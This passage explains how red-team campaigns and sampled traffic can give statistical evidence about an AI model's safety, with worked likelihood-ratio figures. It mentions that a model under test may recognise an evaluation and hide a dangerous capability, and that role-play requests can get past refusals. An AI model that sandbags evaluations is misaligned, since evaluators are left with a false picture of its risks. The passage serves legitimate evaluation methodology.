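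Skilled testers can also provide stronger evidence of safety than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure for the same reduction, if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

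Developers can estimate the first percentage by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, but the estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the campaign and hides what it can do. Kaur also warns that a campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the tester adapts each prompt to the previous responses.

Finding a failure in such a campaign doesn't show how common it will be. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to ever occur in practice, or miss others by looking in the wrong place.

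Evaluators can use the results of adversarial tests to design a better sample. If red-teamers find that a certain style of role-play gets past a model's refusals, evaluators can label such requests in the traffic and sample them more often. They will then see more of these failures, and dividing each result by its recorded selection probability keeps the extra failures from inflating the estimated harm rate.
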